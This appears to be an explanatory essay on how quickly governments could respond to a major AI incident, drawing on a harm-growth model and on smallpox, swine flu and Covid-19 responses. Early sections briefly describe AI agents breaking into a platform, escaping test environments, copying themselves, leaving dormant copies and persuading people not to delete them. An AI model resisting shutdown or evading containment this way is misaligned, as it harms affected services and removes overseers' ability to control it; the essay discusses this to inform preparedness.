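# Can governments respond fast enough to a major AI incident?

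## What a fast response to an AI incident has to do

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm because someone misuses it, it malfunctions, or it acts outside its operators' control. The company that runs the system can often handle the incident alone. But a large incident could spread to hospitals, banks or power grids that the company has no authority over, and a government would then have to act while the damage was still growing. It is unclear how quickly governments can do this. Most of the evidence comes from emergencies that did not involve AI, and the main AI cases date from the summer of 2026.

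Research on AI safety has mostly concentrated on prevention, but that has begun to change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) added "societal resilience" to its research agenda as a separate field, arguing that the growing number of misuse and malfunction incidents shows prevention is not enough. Jackson (2026), of the US research institute RAND, argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging incidents may become a persistent feature of life with AI. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

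### Models, incidents and loss of control

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, so a government cannot recall a model once its weights are public. Casper and colleagues estimate that the models anyone can download are roughly 3 to 12 months behind the frontier.

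An AI agent is a model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code, with little human direction. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies for standards, electronic intelligence and cybersecurity. It uses the term "super intelligence" where most people write "AI". It describes an agent as a model plus the software that gives it tools, and says one system may contain many agents working together.

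Official definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts only events that lead to harm, for instance to people's health or to critical infrastructure. It uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for an event that could plausibly lead to such harm (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). The EU's AI Act also leaves near misses out of its "serious incidents" (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*), but California's law covers some cases of a model deceiving its own developer before anyone is hurt. The wider definition is more useful for judging speed, because a government that starts the clock only after harm occurs has already lost the hours when responding would have been easiest.

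Catastrophe is at the top of the scale. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at the scale of a major natural disaster, meaning at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

Loss of control is the AI incident that worries specialists most, but they define it in several ways. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), applies the term to situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the system is outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.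 It also notes that experts disagree about how likely this is. An agent that escapes its test environment for an afternoon, until its operator switches it off, might meet RAND's definition but would fall well short of the stricter one. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) responds to these varied definitions by grading loss of control from deviation through bounded to strict. RAND's definition best suits a study of government response because it includes events that a response could still stop.

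### Containing, shutting down, repairing

Suppose an AI agent has stolen passwords and is moving through the computers of a hospital group. Containment means stopping the harm from spreading, without necessarily ending its source. Technicians cut the links between the infected hospital and the others, but the agent keeps running inside the infected one. Shutdown means stopping the AI system from running or being used. The company that hosts the model ends the agent's processes and blocks the account that started them. Remediation means repairing the damage and restoring services, so staff change every password, rebuild the machines and recover the patient records.

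Some of these jobs take much longer than others. Cutting a network link can take minutes once somebody gives the order, while rebuilding a hospital's computers could take weeks. A government can also succeed at one job and fail at the others. Shutting down the agent doesn't restore the scrambled records, and it may not end the threat if the agent has copied itself elsewhere.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) therefore adds a "threat neutralization" step between containment and recovery. He argues that if responders relax containment before removing the threat, they return to where they started. Reconnecting the hospital too early would be a small-scale example of this mistake. A hostile system might also leave dormant copies on scattered devices or try to talk people out of deleting it.

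### Six stages, and two kinds of speed

Whatever the aim, a government's response passes through six stages:

1. Detection: somebody notices that something is wrong.
2. Diagnosis: somebody works out what is happening and what is causing it.
3. Decision: a responsible official chooses what to do.
4. Legal authority: the government finds or obtains a power that lets it give the order.
5. Execution: people and machines carry the order out.
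6. Verification: somebody checks that the order worked.

Published schemes divide incident response into different phases. The scheme from NIST, NSA and CISA has five: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. China's Emergency Response Law, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, has four: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Both schemes use "response" to cover nearly everything between the alarm and the result. That is reasonable in guidance for companies, which can switch off their own machines without permission. But a state usually needs a legal power to switch off someone else's machines, and finding one can take longer than switching them off.

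Detection depends heavily on people outside government. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out. Companies' own monitoring is also incomplete. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which 38.3% of incidents were reported by humans rather than automated monitors. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, writes that laboratories moved quickly to lock things down after agents reached real systems in the summer of 2026, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

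Diagnosis should be a separate stage because incidents that look the same can need different remedies. A power grid might be failing because a foreign hacker is using an AI model to attack it, because a model is faulty, or because an AI agent is pursuing a goal nobody gave it. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from a NIST workshop, distinguishes attacks on an AI system from harm caused by its misuse or malfunction, and outlines plans for different guidance on each. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAND rehearsed the problem in four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" scenario, in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council had to recommend a response.

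Once officials have correctly diagnosed an incident, they must still decide when to act. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, which leaves officials to argue about the threshold during the emergency. Existing response plans are of limited help because, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), they are poorly tailored to frontier AI.

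The last step is verification. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume work. If the check fails, the government has to return to diagnosis, and the response takes longer. (Gruetzemacher uses "verification" for an earlier step, between detection and response.)

Execution speed is the time from a government's decision to the result it ordered. It includes finding the legal authority and carrying out the order, but not noticing the incident, diagnosing it or deciding what to do. A fire brigade that puts out a fire twenty minutes after the call has executed fast, even if the fire burned unnoticed for hours before.

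A government can be slow to notice an incident, slow to decide what to do, or slow to carry out its decision, and these delays have different causes. A government that is slow to notice may have poor monitoring or companies that keep quiet, while one that is slow to decide may have unclear thresholds for acting or may be cautious. One that is slow to carry out its decision may have weak state capacity, meaning too little of the staff, money, information or legal power it needs to act. Emergency authority, a legal power to act at once and skip steps that normally come first, is one remedy, but it doesn't help a government that has not yet heard of the incident.

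### What delay costs

A simple model shows why hours might matter. Suppose a harm doubles every *d* hours, and *T* hours pass between its start and the moment the response stops it. The harm has time to double *T/d* times, so it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d).

If harm doubles every 6 hours (*d* = 6), it doubles once during a 6-hour response and eight times during a 48-hour response, which multiplies it by 256. The slower response takes eight times as long and ends with 128 times as much harm.

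| Total response time | Growth if harm doubles every 6 hours | Growth if harm doubles every 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 2 | 1.2 |
| 24 hours | 16 | 2 |
| 48 hours | 256 | 4 |
| 72 hours | 4,096 | 8 |

These numbers are illustrative. Six hours makes the arithmetic easy but doesn't come from a real incident. In the table, the result depends as much on the doubling time as on the response, and officials would probably not know the doubling time during the event.

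In this model, each hour saved reduces growth by the same factor, whichever stage it comes from. If noticing, diagnosing and deciding take 36 of the 48 hours and execution takes 12, halving the execution time lowers the growth factor from 256 to 128, while halving the time for the earlier stages lowers it to 32. A government should therefore find out how long each stage takes before deciding where to spend its effort. It can also use the formula to set a time limit. To hold growth to a factor *F*, the whole response must take no longer than *d* × log₂*F*. With a six-hour doubling time, keeping the harm below ten times its starting size leaves about 20 hours for the whole response.

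California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 15 days for other critical incidents, according to Sidhu and colleagues. New York's limit is 72 hours, according to Zhang and colleagues. A company may report sooner, but if it took the full 72 hours and the government had no other source, a harm that doubled every six hours would grow about 4,000-fold before any official heard of it.

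Fifteen days would allow 60 doublings, which would multiply the harm by more than a billion billion. No real harm can grow that much, and the model's most obvious flaw is that it has no such limit. An agent that spreads through one type of server eventually runs out of such servers. After that, another day of delay adds little new spread, though the outage continues. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) borrows a sequence of phases from epidemiology, in which a type of incident is rare at first, then expands rapidly, and may settle at a persistently high level, and constant doubling can describe only the rapid expansion.

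The model also fails when the harm is instant. If a thief publishes the weights of a dangerous model, strangers may have copied them before anyone in government knows, and the government can't recover those copies however fast it acts. For systems that interact faster than people can supervise them, Gruetzemacher recommends installing automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls, which means people make the decision months before the incident.

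Executing an order quickly matters less when harm grows slowly and unnoticed. If the harm doubles every three months, a 48-hour delay in executing an order adds less than 2% to it. But if nobody notices for three years, it doubles twelve times and grows by a factor of 4,096, as much as in the 72-hour emergency. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), describes loss of control this way, as a gradual erosion of human oversight that is already under way. Nearly all the delay would then come from detecting the problem, and a government practised in emergencies would have little advantage.

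### What past emergencies can show

There have been too few major AI emergencies to calculate an average response time, so any estimate has to draw on other fields. These comparisons are most useful for execution, because finding a legal power, reaching the people who must act and paying them are much the same work whether the order concerns vaccines, aircraft or computers. A past case can show that a state once completed such a step in a given time, and what it skipped to do so. Execution is also usually better documented, since orders carry a date and often an hour, while it can be hard to establish when somebody first noticed a problem.

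Selection bias is a serious problem in judging how fast governments respond to emergencies. People remember New York's mass vaccination of 1947 and the closing of United States airspace on 11 September 2001 because they were fast. Emergencies in which an agency delayed for a month are less likely to become famous. A few successes show that governments can respond fast under some conditions, but not how often they do, so researchers should also measure how long the failures and partial successes took.

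Software can also copy itself across the world in seconds, whereas a virus needs people to carry it and a broken bridge stays where it is. But frontier models run on large numbers of specialised chips in buildings with addresses and power lines, which makes some of them easier to find than an infected traveller. That advantage shrinks once a capable model's weights are public.

The main weakness of any analogy with other emergencies is that an AI system may react to attempts to contain it. A bridge does not resist repair, and a virus can evolve but cannot read the health department's plans. Gruetzemacher mainly divides loss-of-control incidents into accidents, which end when responders break the link driving them, and incidents involving a hostile system, which adapts and works against each measure. With a hostile system, *d* in the growth model would no longer be fixed, because the first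 attempt at containment might prompt the system to spread faster. Cases without an opponent are therefore a fair guide to accidents, but they probably make governments look faster than they would be against a hostile system.

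## Mass vaccination in New York in 1947 and against swine flu in 1976

In April 1947 New York City vaccinated millions of people against smallpox within a few weeks. People who think governments have become slow often cite this campaign, usually with the figure of 6.35 million people in under a month. That figure is doubtful, but the campaign is still good evidence of how quickly a government can carry out a decision. In 1976 the federal government set out to vaccinate the whole country against a new strain of influenza, but the epidemic it feared never came. This programme is more useful for judging the consequences of a false alarm.

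### A month to recognise smallpox

Eugene Le Bar, a 47-year-old businessman living in Mexico, got off a bus in Manhattan with his wife on 1 March 1947. He already had a headache and a rash. Bellevue Hospital admitted him on 5 March and three days later sent him to Willard Parker, the city's hospital for communicable diseases, where he died on 10 March. *The Panic of 1947* (Oppenheimer, 2009) recounts that his doctors considered four diagnoses but not smallpox, mainly because he had a vaccination scar from childhood.

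Two people who had been at Willard Parker at the same time then fell ill. One was a 22-month-old girl, whose rash doctors took for chickenpox. The other was Ismael Acosta, a hospital orderly in his twenties, who spent five days in Bellevue's skin ward before doctors moved him back to Willard Parker. The Health Department first suspected smallpox around 28 March, and laboratory tests confirmed it on 4 April.

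Detection and diagnosis therefore took 30 days from Le Bar's admission to hospital. Few New York doctors had ever seen a case of smallpox, and they also raised false alarms. The department examined about 300 suspected smallpox patients who turned out to have something else. Israel Weinstein, the city's health commissioner, reportedly suggested afterwards that the hospital should have caught the first case. According to Duffy's *A History of Public Health in New York City*, this may have annoyed the head of the hospitals department, a close friend of the mayor. The mayor replaced Weinstein that November.

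The city could withstand a month's delay because smallpox spreads slowly, taking about two weeks to pass from one person to the next. Only 12 people caught it in the outbreak.

### The campaign

Once the diagnosis was certain, the decision took less than a day. Weinstein and his aides went to the mayor, William O'Dwyer, who gave them permission for a mass campaign. On the same day, 4 April, Weinstein urged everyone who had not been vaccinated since childhood to get vaccinated again. The Easter Parade two days later drew an estimated 1.25 million people.

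Legal authority was not an obstacle either, since vaccination was voluntary and free. The Health Department had stronger powers if it needed them. Duffy writes that during a tugboat strike in February 1946, five days after the mayor proclaimed an emergency, the previous commissioner declared a state of "imminent peril" and ordered industry to shut down to save fuel. Duffy thinks the order may have been unnecessary, because a federal office had underestimated the available fuel.

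The city opened free clinics in hospitals, schools, and police and fire stations. Caitlin Hollander's biographical article on Weinstein counts 179 of them. The Red Cross and off-duty police and firefighters helped run them, and air-raid wardens from the Second World War went door to door telling people where to go. The department's press chief gave reporters all the information he had, hoping that frankness would prevent a panic.

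The campaign drew fairly little attention in its first week. *The 1947 Smallpox Vaccination Campaign in New York City, Revisited* (Sepkowitz, 2004) found that the *New York Times* covered it mostly in short articles on page 21. The city estimated that about 600,000 people came to be vaccinated. Then Acosta's wife Carmen died of smallpox, and on 13 April the story was on the front page. Weinstein vaccinated O'Dwyer, who called on all 7.8 million residents to get vaccinated too.

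Three days later the vaccine ran out. Marshall's *The Last Mass Vaccine Campaign in New York City* puts the city's initial supply at roughly half a million doses, while Oppenheimer puts it at 650,000. By 16 April the city had distributed 1.2 million. Almost 800,000 of these came from the Army and Navy and about 400,000 from the city's own laboratories. Private manufacturers had supplied only 42,000, far fewer than they had promised. Police had to break up a crowd of several hundred outside one clinic. After days of telling people to hurry, officials now told them that waiting a few days would not endanger their health.

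O'Dwyer had called the manufacturers to an emergency meeting, and they worked around the clock. On 17 April more than a million doses arrived and the clinics vaccinated half a million people. The shortage was brief, but the city would have run out sooner without the military's stock. The clinics also had staffing problems. The city offered doctors $8 for a three-hour session, but few volunteered, and a woman dressed as a nurse gave 500 people water instead of vaccine before anyone stopped her.

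The city declared the outbreak over on 24 April, began closing clinics two days later and shut the last one on 3 May. Two of the 12 patients had died.

It's doubtful that mass vaccination ended the outbreak. By 15 April investigators had traced every known case back to Le Bar and had isolated or vaccinated the contacts they found, a method known as ring vaccination. Sepkowitz concludes that this had in all likelihood already stopped the disease. Only about 1.2 million doses had been distributed by then, so most of the vaccinations came afterwards. Weinstein argued that without the campaign the city might have had 4,310 cases and 902 deaths. He multiplied the cases and deaths in a 1901 epidemic by 2.2, roughly the factor by which the city's population had grown. This assumes that contact tracing would have had no effect.

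Continuing the vaccinations after 15 April was still defensible, because an infected person can feel well for about two weeks and investigators could have missed someone. But by then the campaign had become a precaution against a second outbreak.

### How many people did the city vaccinate?

The figure of 6.35 million comes from Weinstein himself, in a November 1947 article quoted in *The Killer That Stalked New York (1950) and the 1947 smallpox outbreak* (Walsh, 2022). He wrote that the city had vaccinated more than 6,350,000 people in less than a month, more than 5,000,000 of them in the two weeks after the mayor's appeal.

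Later writers give different dates for the vaccinations. The National Library of Medicine's *The 20th Century Threat* says all 6.35 million took place within two weeks, apparently by merging Weinstein's two numbers. *Vaccinating Millions in a Few Days* (Najera, 2024) gives three weeks. The Health Department itself dated the total from 28 March to 5 May 1947, nearly six weeks, although it did not appeal to the public until a week into that period. Oppenheimer reports only 500,000 vaccinations in the first two weeks, which contradicts Weinstein's five million if both mean the two weeks after the mayor's appeal.

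The medical historians disagree about the total as well as the dates. *Mass Smallpox Vaccination and Cardiac Deaths, New York City, 1947* (Thorpe, Mostashari and colleagues, 2004) accepts 6.35 million for the 29 days from 4 April to 2 May. It uses newspapers and Health Department records to estimate that the city vaccinated between 500,000 and a million people a day from 17 to 21 April. But it takes the total from Weinstein's article, so it is not independent evidence for that figure.

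Sepkowitz added up the daily numbers in the *Times* and got about 2.5 million. He also found that the newspaper's running total rose from 3.45 million on 21 April to 4.4 million the next day, although that day's report added only 200,000 people, leaving about 750,000 unexplained.

A third estimate dates from before the campaign was over. *Millions Vaccinated* (1947), a cable in the New Zealand newspaper Chronicle (Levin), reported that a state health official said on 26 April that 4.5 million people had been vaccinated in three weeks.

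| Source | People vaccinated | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weinstein, quoted by Walsh | over 5 million | two weeks after the mayor's appeal | over 357,000 |
| Thorpe and colleagues | 6.35 million | 29 days | 219,000 |
| State official, in Chronicle (Levin) | 4.5 million | three weeks | 214,000 |
| Sepkowitz, from daily reports | about 2.5 million | about 29 days | 86,000 |

If the state official was right, reaching Weinstein's total required another 1.85 million vaccinations in the week when the city was closing its clinics. Late reports from private doctors, who had also received vaccine, might account for some of the difference. Weinstein's own statements during the campaign also make the two-week figure look high. WNYC's *Smallpox in New York City* (2000) summarises a broadcast soon after the shortage in which he said that the city had vaccinated more than 1.5 million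 people in less than a week. To pass five million in two weeks, it would have had to vaccinate about 3.5 million more in the following week or so.

If instead the running total of 3.45 million was right on 21 April, and the city kept vaccinating 200,000 people a day until it began closing clinics on the 26th, the final total would be about 4.45 million, very close to the state official's estimate. This calculation is rough, since it relies on one newspaper total and ignores the daily reports behind it. Still, somewhere between 2.5 and 4.5 million seems more likely than 6.35 million. Even 2.5 million would be almost a third of the city in a month. Weinstein said that in 1902 New York had taken six months to vaccinate 800,000 people.

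### Why early 2021 was so much slower

New York gave its first Covid-19 vaccination on 14 December 2020. By 10 January, 27 days later, it had reportedly given 203,181 doses, or about 7,500 a day. Weinstein's figure of five million vaccinations in two weeks in 1947 is 47 times that daily rate.

Much of that ratio comes from comparing the best two weeks of 1947 with the first four weeks of the Covid-19 campaign, when clinics were just starting. Over all 29 days of the smallpox campaign, Weinstein's total gives a ratio of about 29 to 1, and Sepkowitz's gives about 11 to 1. The Covid-19 campaign was also speeding up. Marshall reports 303,671 doses by 14 January, about 100,000 more than four days earlier, though some of those doses may have been given earlier and reported late.

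Selection bias also inflates the ratio, since the 1947 campaign was a record. The 1902 campaign in the same city averaged about 4,400 people a day, in a population less than half as large. By that standard, the pace in early 2021 was ordinary. But regression to the mean alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 11 to 1, let alone 47 to 1.

Vaccine supply explains much of the remaining difference. Smallpox vaccine was an old product, and the Army and Navy could hand over hundreds of thousands of doses within days, whereas Covid-19 vaccine had only just gone into production. City & State's *Why can't NYC vaccinate like it's 1947?* reported in January 2021 that New York had given about 110,000 people a first dose and had used 25% of the doses it had received. That implies it had received about 440,000. If staff had used all of them, the city would still have reached fewer than a fifth as many people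 as in Sepkowitz's low count for 1947.

The same numbers are also the best evidence that the city was slow. Three quarters of the vaccine was unused, so the shortage of doses did not hold the city back in those weeks. The first Covid-19 vaccines needed freezers, which made it harder to open clinics in police stations, but storage can only partly explain the delay because most of the unused doses had already reached the city.

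The need for two doses explains even less. Most of the injections up to mid-January were first doses, because the second was due three or four weeks after the first. Some hospitals may have held vaccine back for second doses, but that would have at most halved the number of people they could vaccinate.

Priority rules probably mattered more. In 1947 Weinstein mentioned priority cases in his broadcasts, but anybody could join the queue. In the first weeks of 2021 most New Yorkers were not yet eligible, and a clinic with spare vaccine could not call in whoever was nearby. Rules like these can save lives when doses are scarce by directing the vaccine to the people most likely to die, but they slow a campaign if staff can't find enough eligible people for the doses they have.

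Who ran the campaign also mattered. In 1947 the city's Health Department managed almost everything, with clinics open day and night, seven days a week. In 2021 Governor Andrew Cuomo gave most of the work to hospital systems in ten regional hubs across the state. Pascal James Imperato, a former city health commissioner, told City & State that this was a mistake, because hospitals treat sick people while health departments run vaccination campaigns. County leaders, who already had plans for mass vaccination, made similar complaints. Vaccinations also dropped sharply at weekends and on holidays because of staffing and management. But the hospitals had a good excuse, since their doctors and nurses were busy with Covid-19 patients (Fortune, 2021) and a crowded vaccination centre could have spread the disease.

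Public trust would limit how many people eventually accepted a vaccine, but it is a poor explanation for what happened in January 2021, when elderly people were queuing for doses and officials were turning others away. Many writers still treat trust as the most important factor. History News Network's *Five Past Vaccine Drives and How They Worked*, an extract from the *New York Times*, describes a public in 1947 with strong faith in medicine and hardly any organised opposition to vaccines.

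Medical procedure had also changed well before Covid-19. Volunteers for smallpox vaccination in the early 2000s sat through several lectures and a long individual interview, then signed a form, according to Sepkowitz. In 1947, Weinstein had told New Yorkers to put an icebag in the armpit if the arm got very sore. The lectures, interview and form are a procedural layer, a set of required steps added to the way a government acts. They have a purpose, since the smallpox vaccine can cause serious harm. Between December 2002 and April 2003, the United States used the same strain of vaccine on 29,584 civilians and 365,000 military personnel, Thorpe and colleagues report. Few civilians had a reason to hurry, because there was no outbreak and the civilian programme was only for first responders, but the armed forces still vaccinated twelve times as many people in those months.

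On this evidence, the shortage of vaccine explains most of the real gap in speed between early 2021 and 1947. Better use of the doses already available could have made vaccination in early 2021 up to about four times as fast, though still slower than in 1947. That improvement would have mattered a great deal in a month when thousands of Americans were dying of Covid-19 every day.

### The epidemic that never came

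The 1976 scare began at Fort Dix, an Army training centre in New Jersey, according to *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study that the federal health department commissioned from the Harvard scholars Neustadt and Fineberg and published in 1978. In January many recruits at the fort came down with respiratory illness, and one of them refused to go into hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. New Jersey's chief epidemiologist bet the fort's senior doctor that the cause was influenza, and the doctor sent samples to the state laboratory to settle the bet. The laboratory found a virus it could not identify and sent it to the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC). On 12 February the CDC's laboratory chief reported swine flu in four cases, including the dead recruit.

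Diagnosis was much faster than in 1947, but it only told officials which virus they had. No laboratory test could tell them how deadly it was. They had several reasons to worry:

- The recruits seemed to have caught it from one another, and scientists had not seen swine flu in so many people without contact with pigs since the 1920s.
- Nobody under 50 was likely to have antibodies to it from an earlier infection.
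- Both of its surface proteins differed from those of the flu viruses then in circulation, and leading experts assumed that a pandemic always followed such a change.
- Experts blamed a similar virus for the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 20 million people worldwide and 500,000 in the United States.

Experts also expected a pandemic soon. On the day of the CDC's finding, the *New York Times* printed an article by Edwin Kilbourne, a respected influenza specialist, who noted that pandemics had come eleven years apart, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and predicted another after the same interval. Three pandemics are very little evidence for a cycle, and Neustadt and Fineberg later listed "overconfidence by specialists in theories spun from meagre evidence" among the programme's main faults.

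President Gerald Ford announced the programme in March, with the aim of vaccinating everyone in the country before December through the state health departments. Congress provided $135 million. Then the programme stalled. Trials had left doubts about the right dose for children, which caused some delay, but liability was the more serious obstacle. Vaccine makers faced possible lawsuits from a large share of the population, and their insurers did not want to cover the risk. In August Congress passed a law requiring people who blamed the vaccine for an injury to bring their claims against the federal government instead of the manufacturers.

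Vaccination began on 1 October, more than six months after the President's announcement. Some of the delay came from making the vaccine, which would have taken months even without any legal problems. But the government had also decided in March to go ahead without settling who would pay if something went wrong, and it needed a new law before it could start. New York avoided both problems in 1947 because it used a vaccine already in stock and powers the city already had.

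| Stage | Smallpox, New York, 1947 | Swine flu, United States, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 23 days from the first hospital admission to the first suspicion of smallpox | a few weeks from the first illnesses at Fort Dix |
| Diagnosis | 7 more days | virus identified on 12 February, severity unknown |
| Decision | same day, widened to all residents 9 days later | in March, within 7 weeks of the diagnosis |
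| Legal authority | mayor's permission, same day | money from Congress, then a liability law in August |
| Execution | 29 days from the appeal to the last clinic's closing | 76 days of vaccination, starting 232 days after the diagnosis |
| Verification | contacts traced after 11 days, outbreak declared over after 20 | monitoring detected a side effect within about two months |

Once it started, the programme moved quickly. It vaccinated more than 40 million civilians in eleven weeks, about 18% of Americans and twice as many as in any earlier flu season. New York had vaccinated a larger share of its residents in a month, even by Sepkowitz's count, but it was a single city where people queued to be vaccinated.

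No epidemic arrived, but the programme's monitoring system detected cases among vaccinated people of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that often causes paralysis and can kill. Nobody had connected the disorder with flu vaccination before. The government suspended the programme on 16 December to study the statistics, and mass vaccination never resumed.

### Acting on a false alarm, and stopping

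Although swine flu proved a false alarm, officials could reasonably have thought in March 1976 that the $135 million would be well spent. If a repeat of 1918 would have killed 500,000 Americans, even a 1% chance of one meant 5,000 expected deaths. If the vaccine prevented all of them, it would have cost $27,000 per expected death. The 1% is only an illustration, and flu had become less deadly by 1976 because antibiotics could treat the pneumonia that had killed many of the victims in 1918.

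The case for injecting people in October was weaker, because by then months had passed without an epidemic. Neustadt and Fineberg fault the officials for "premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided" and for not preparing to reconsider. The government could have ordered the doses in March, stored them, and used them only if the virus appeared again.

But a government that waited for proof would have protected only a minority of people in time. At the pace the programme reached, vaccinating the whole country would have taken more than a year, and a pandemic could have crossed it in weeks. As a compromise, the government could have vaccinated the people most at risk, held the rest of the stock, and fixed a date for reconsidering. In *Reflections*, the last chapter of their study, Neustadt and Fineberg put the review of programmes first among the subjects they thought a health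 secretary should consider.

The 1976 programme could at least be stopped quickly, because it included a surveillance system that Neustadt and Fineberg call better than anything before it. New York had much less information about vaccine harms in 1947. Weinstein denied that the vaccine had killed anyone, while Najera mentions a few confirmed deaths and the National Library of Medicine counts six, three times as many as smallpox killed. Thorpe and colleagues later searched the city's death certificates and found no rise in deaths from heart disease, but their method could not have detected an increase of a few deaths. People still remember the campaign as a triumph, although the city kept vaccinating for more than two weeks after contact tracing had probably ended the outbreak.

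The 1976 programme got no such credit, although Neustadt and Fineberg thought it might count as a qualified success. People in Washington called it a fiasco, and more than a year later the officials and scientists involved still became visibly upset when they talked about it. A false alarm like this is harmful because officials who have been through one may hesitate the next time, when the danger could be real.

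Some of the swine flu vaccine also protected against A/Victoria, an ordinary flu strain that was dangerous to old people and those with lung disease. There was no separate vaccine against A/Victoria, so when the government suspended the programme, it withheld the only one available. On 29 January 1977 A/Victoria broke out in a Miami nursing home. Joseph Califano, who had been health secretary for less than two weeks, had to choose between leaving vulnerable people unprotected and releasing a vaccine that might cause paralysis. He released it for high-risk groups.

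A government that shuts down an AI model over a suspected danger could face a similar choice if hospitals or banks depend on it. Unlike Califano's department, which could not undo a vaccination, the government could usually switch the model back on if the alarm proved false. That makes it easier to justify acting early on weak evidence, provided someone has worked out beforehand which services would stop and who has the authority to restart them.

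## Covid-19: tests, vaccines and distribution

Governments had to do several jobs at once during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the same government could do one quickly and another slowly. The United States took weeks to get a working test to its laboratories. It had a new vaccine within a year but missed its first vaccination target by about 17 million people. In Britain, the most harmful delays came before the government had ordered anything.

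### Testing in the United States and South Korea

South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first case on 20 January 2020, nine days after China published the virus's genome, and regulators in both countries approved a first test on 4 February. Yet by mid-March South Korea had tested more than 290,000 people, while American laboratories had run about 60,000 tests, according to The Japan Times (2020). South Korea had 51 million people and the United States had 330 million, so South Korea's testing rate per head was about 31 times the American rate.

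South Korea brought in private companies before it had a testing method to share with them. On 27 January, with four known cases, health officials called more than 20 medical companies to a meeting at Seoul's railway station during the Lunar New Year holiday and promised them fast approval. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025) describes what followed. The national disease agency invited applications on 28 January and published its own testing method the next day so that companies could work from it. It accepted only kits that performed at least as well as that method. On 7 February, three days after the first approval, 47 medical institutions began testing patients. Their staff had first completed training and passed a proficiency test.

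These steps took 10 days, compared with about 60 for the Zika virus in 2016. South Korea had set up its emergency approval procedure after an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, infected 186 people and killed 38 in 2015. During that outbreak it had no approved test, and laboratories lost time while officials worked out which unlicensed products were safe to use. Park and colleagues, who work for the agency they praise, say the 10 days depended on the Covid-19 test using the same basic technique as the Zika test. They expect the steps to take longer for a completely new pathogen. A government facing its first large AI incident would be closer to South Korea's position in 2015, before it had an emergency procedure, than to its position in 2020.

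Testing capacity also took time to build. Park and colleagues say it rose from 2,000 to 20,000 tests a day as private laboratories joined. *Response to COVID-19 in South Korea and implications for lifting stringent interventions* gives a more gradual rise, from 3,000 tests a day on 7 February to 15,000–20,000 at the end of March.

In the United States the CDC, the federal disease agency, made the test itself, as it usually does for new diseases. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, authorised it one day after receiving the complete application. But the kit failed in many of the laboratories that received it. The HHS Office of Inspector General, in *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), gives the dates:

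- 10 February: the CDC told the FDA that 10 public health laboratories had trouble with one component of the kit.
- 12 February: the number had risen to 26.
- 21 February: the CDC revealed that only seven public health laboratories were using the test. The FDA had assumed there were dozens.
- 26 February: the FDA allowed laboratories to leave out the faulty component.
- 29 February: the FDA allowed qualified laboratories to use their own tests before it had reviewed them.

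The faulty component was meant to detect related viruses in case the new one mutated. The test worked without it, but laboratories waited 16 days for permission to omit it. A few also had trouble with a second component.

### Why the American test failed, and why nobody replaced it

A second audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), found that the CDC gave the job to a research laboratory with two or three scientists. The laboratory had never manufactured test kits and had no written procedures for doing so. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 more staff and got about 13, some of them part-time. To check the kit, the scientists needed synthetic viral material, but outside manufacturers could not start making it for at least two weeks. So they persuaded another CDC laboratory to make it alongside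 the kit's ingredients, a practice that laboratory normally avoided because of the risk of contamination. The CDC then shipped kits before it had finished quality control.

An FDA official who visited the CDC concluded that contamination during manufacturing had caused the failure. The CDC's analysis was inconclusive, and the second audit reports only that nobody could rule out contamination. If the official was right, a shortcut taken to save about two weeks caused a delay of more than two weeks.

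*Delayed Laboratory Response to COVID-19 Caused by Molecular Diagnostic Contamination* reports that European laboratories also received contaminated ingredients from commercial suppliers, which delayed testing in several countries. But 38 laboratories in 24 European countries could already test for the virus by 29 January. The United States had only one authorised test until 29 February, so a fault in that test delayed testing nationwide.

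Other American laboratories could have filled the gap, but the rules made that hard. In normal times, a hospital or university could develop a test for its own patients with less scrutiny. Once the government declared an emergency, such a test needed FDA authorisation first. Emergency authority is meant to let officials skip steps, and the declaration did make vaccines and drugs easier to approve, but it added a step for these tests. The inspector general also found that many laboratories did not know they were allowed to apply.

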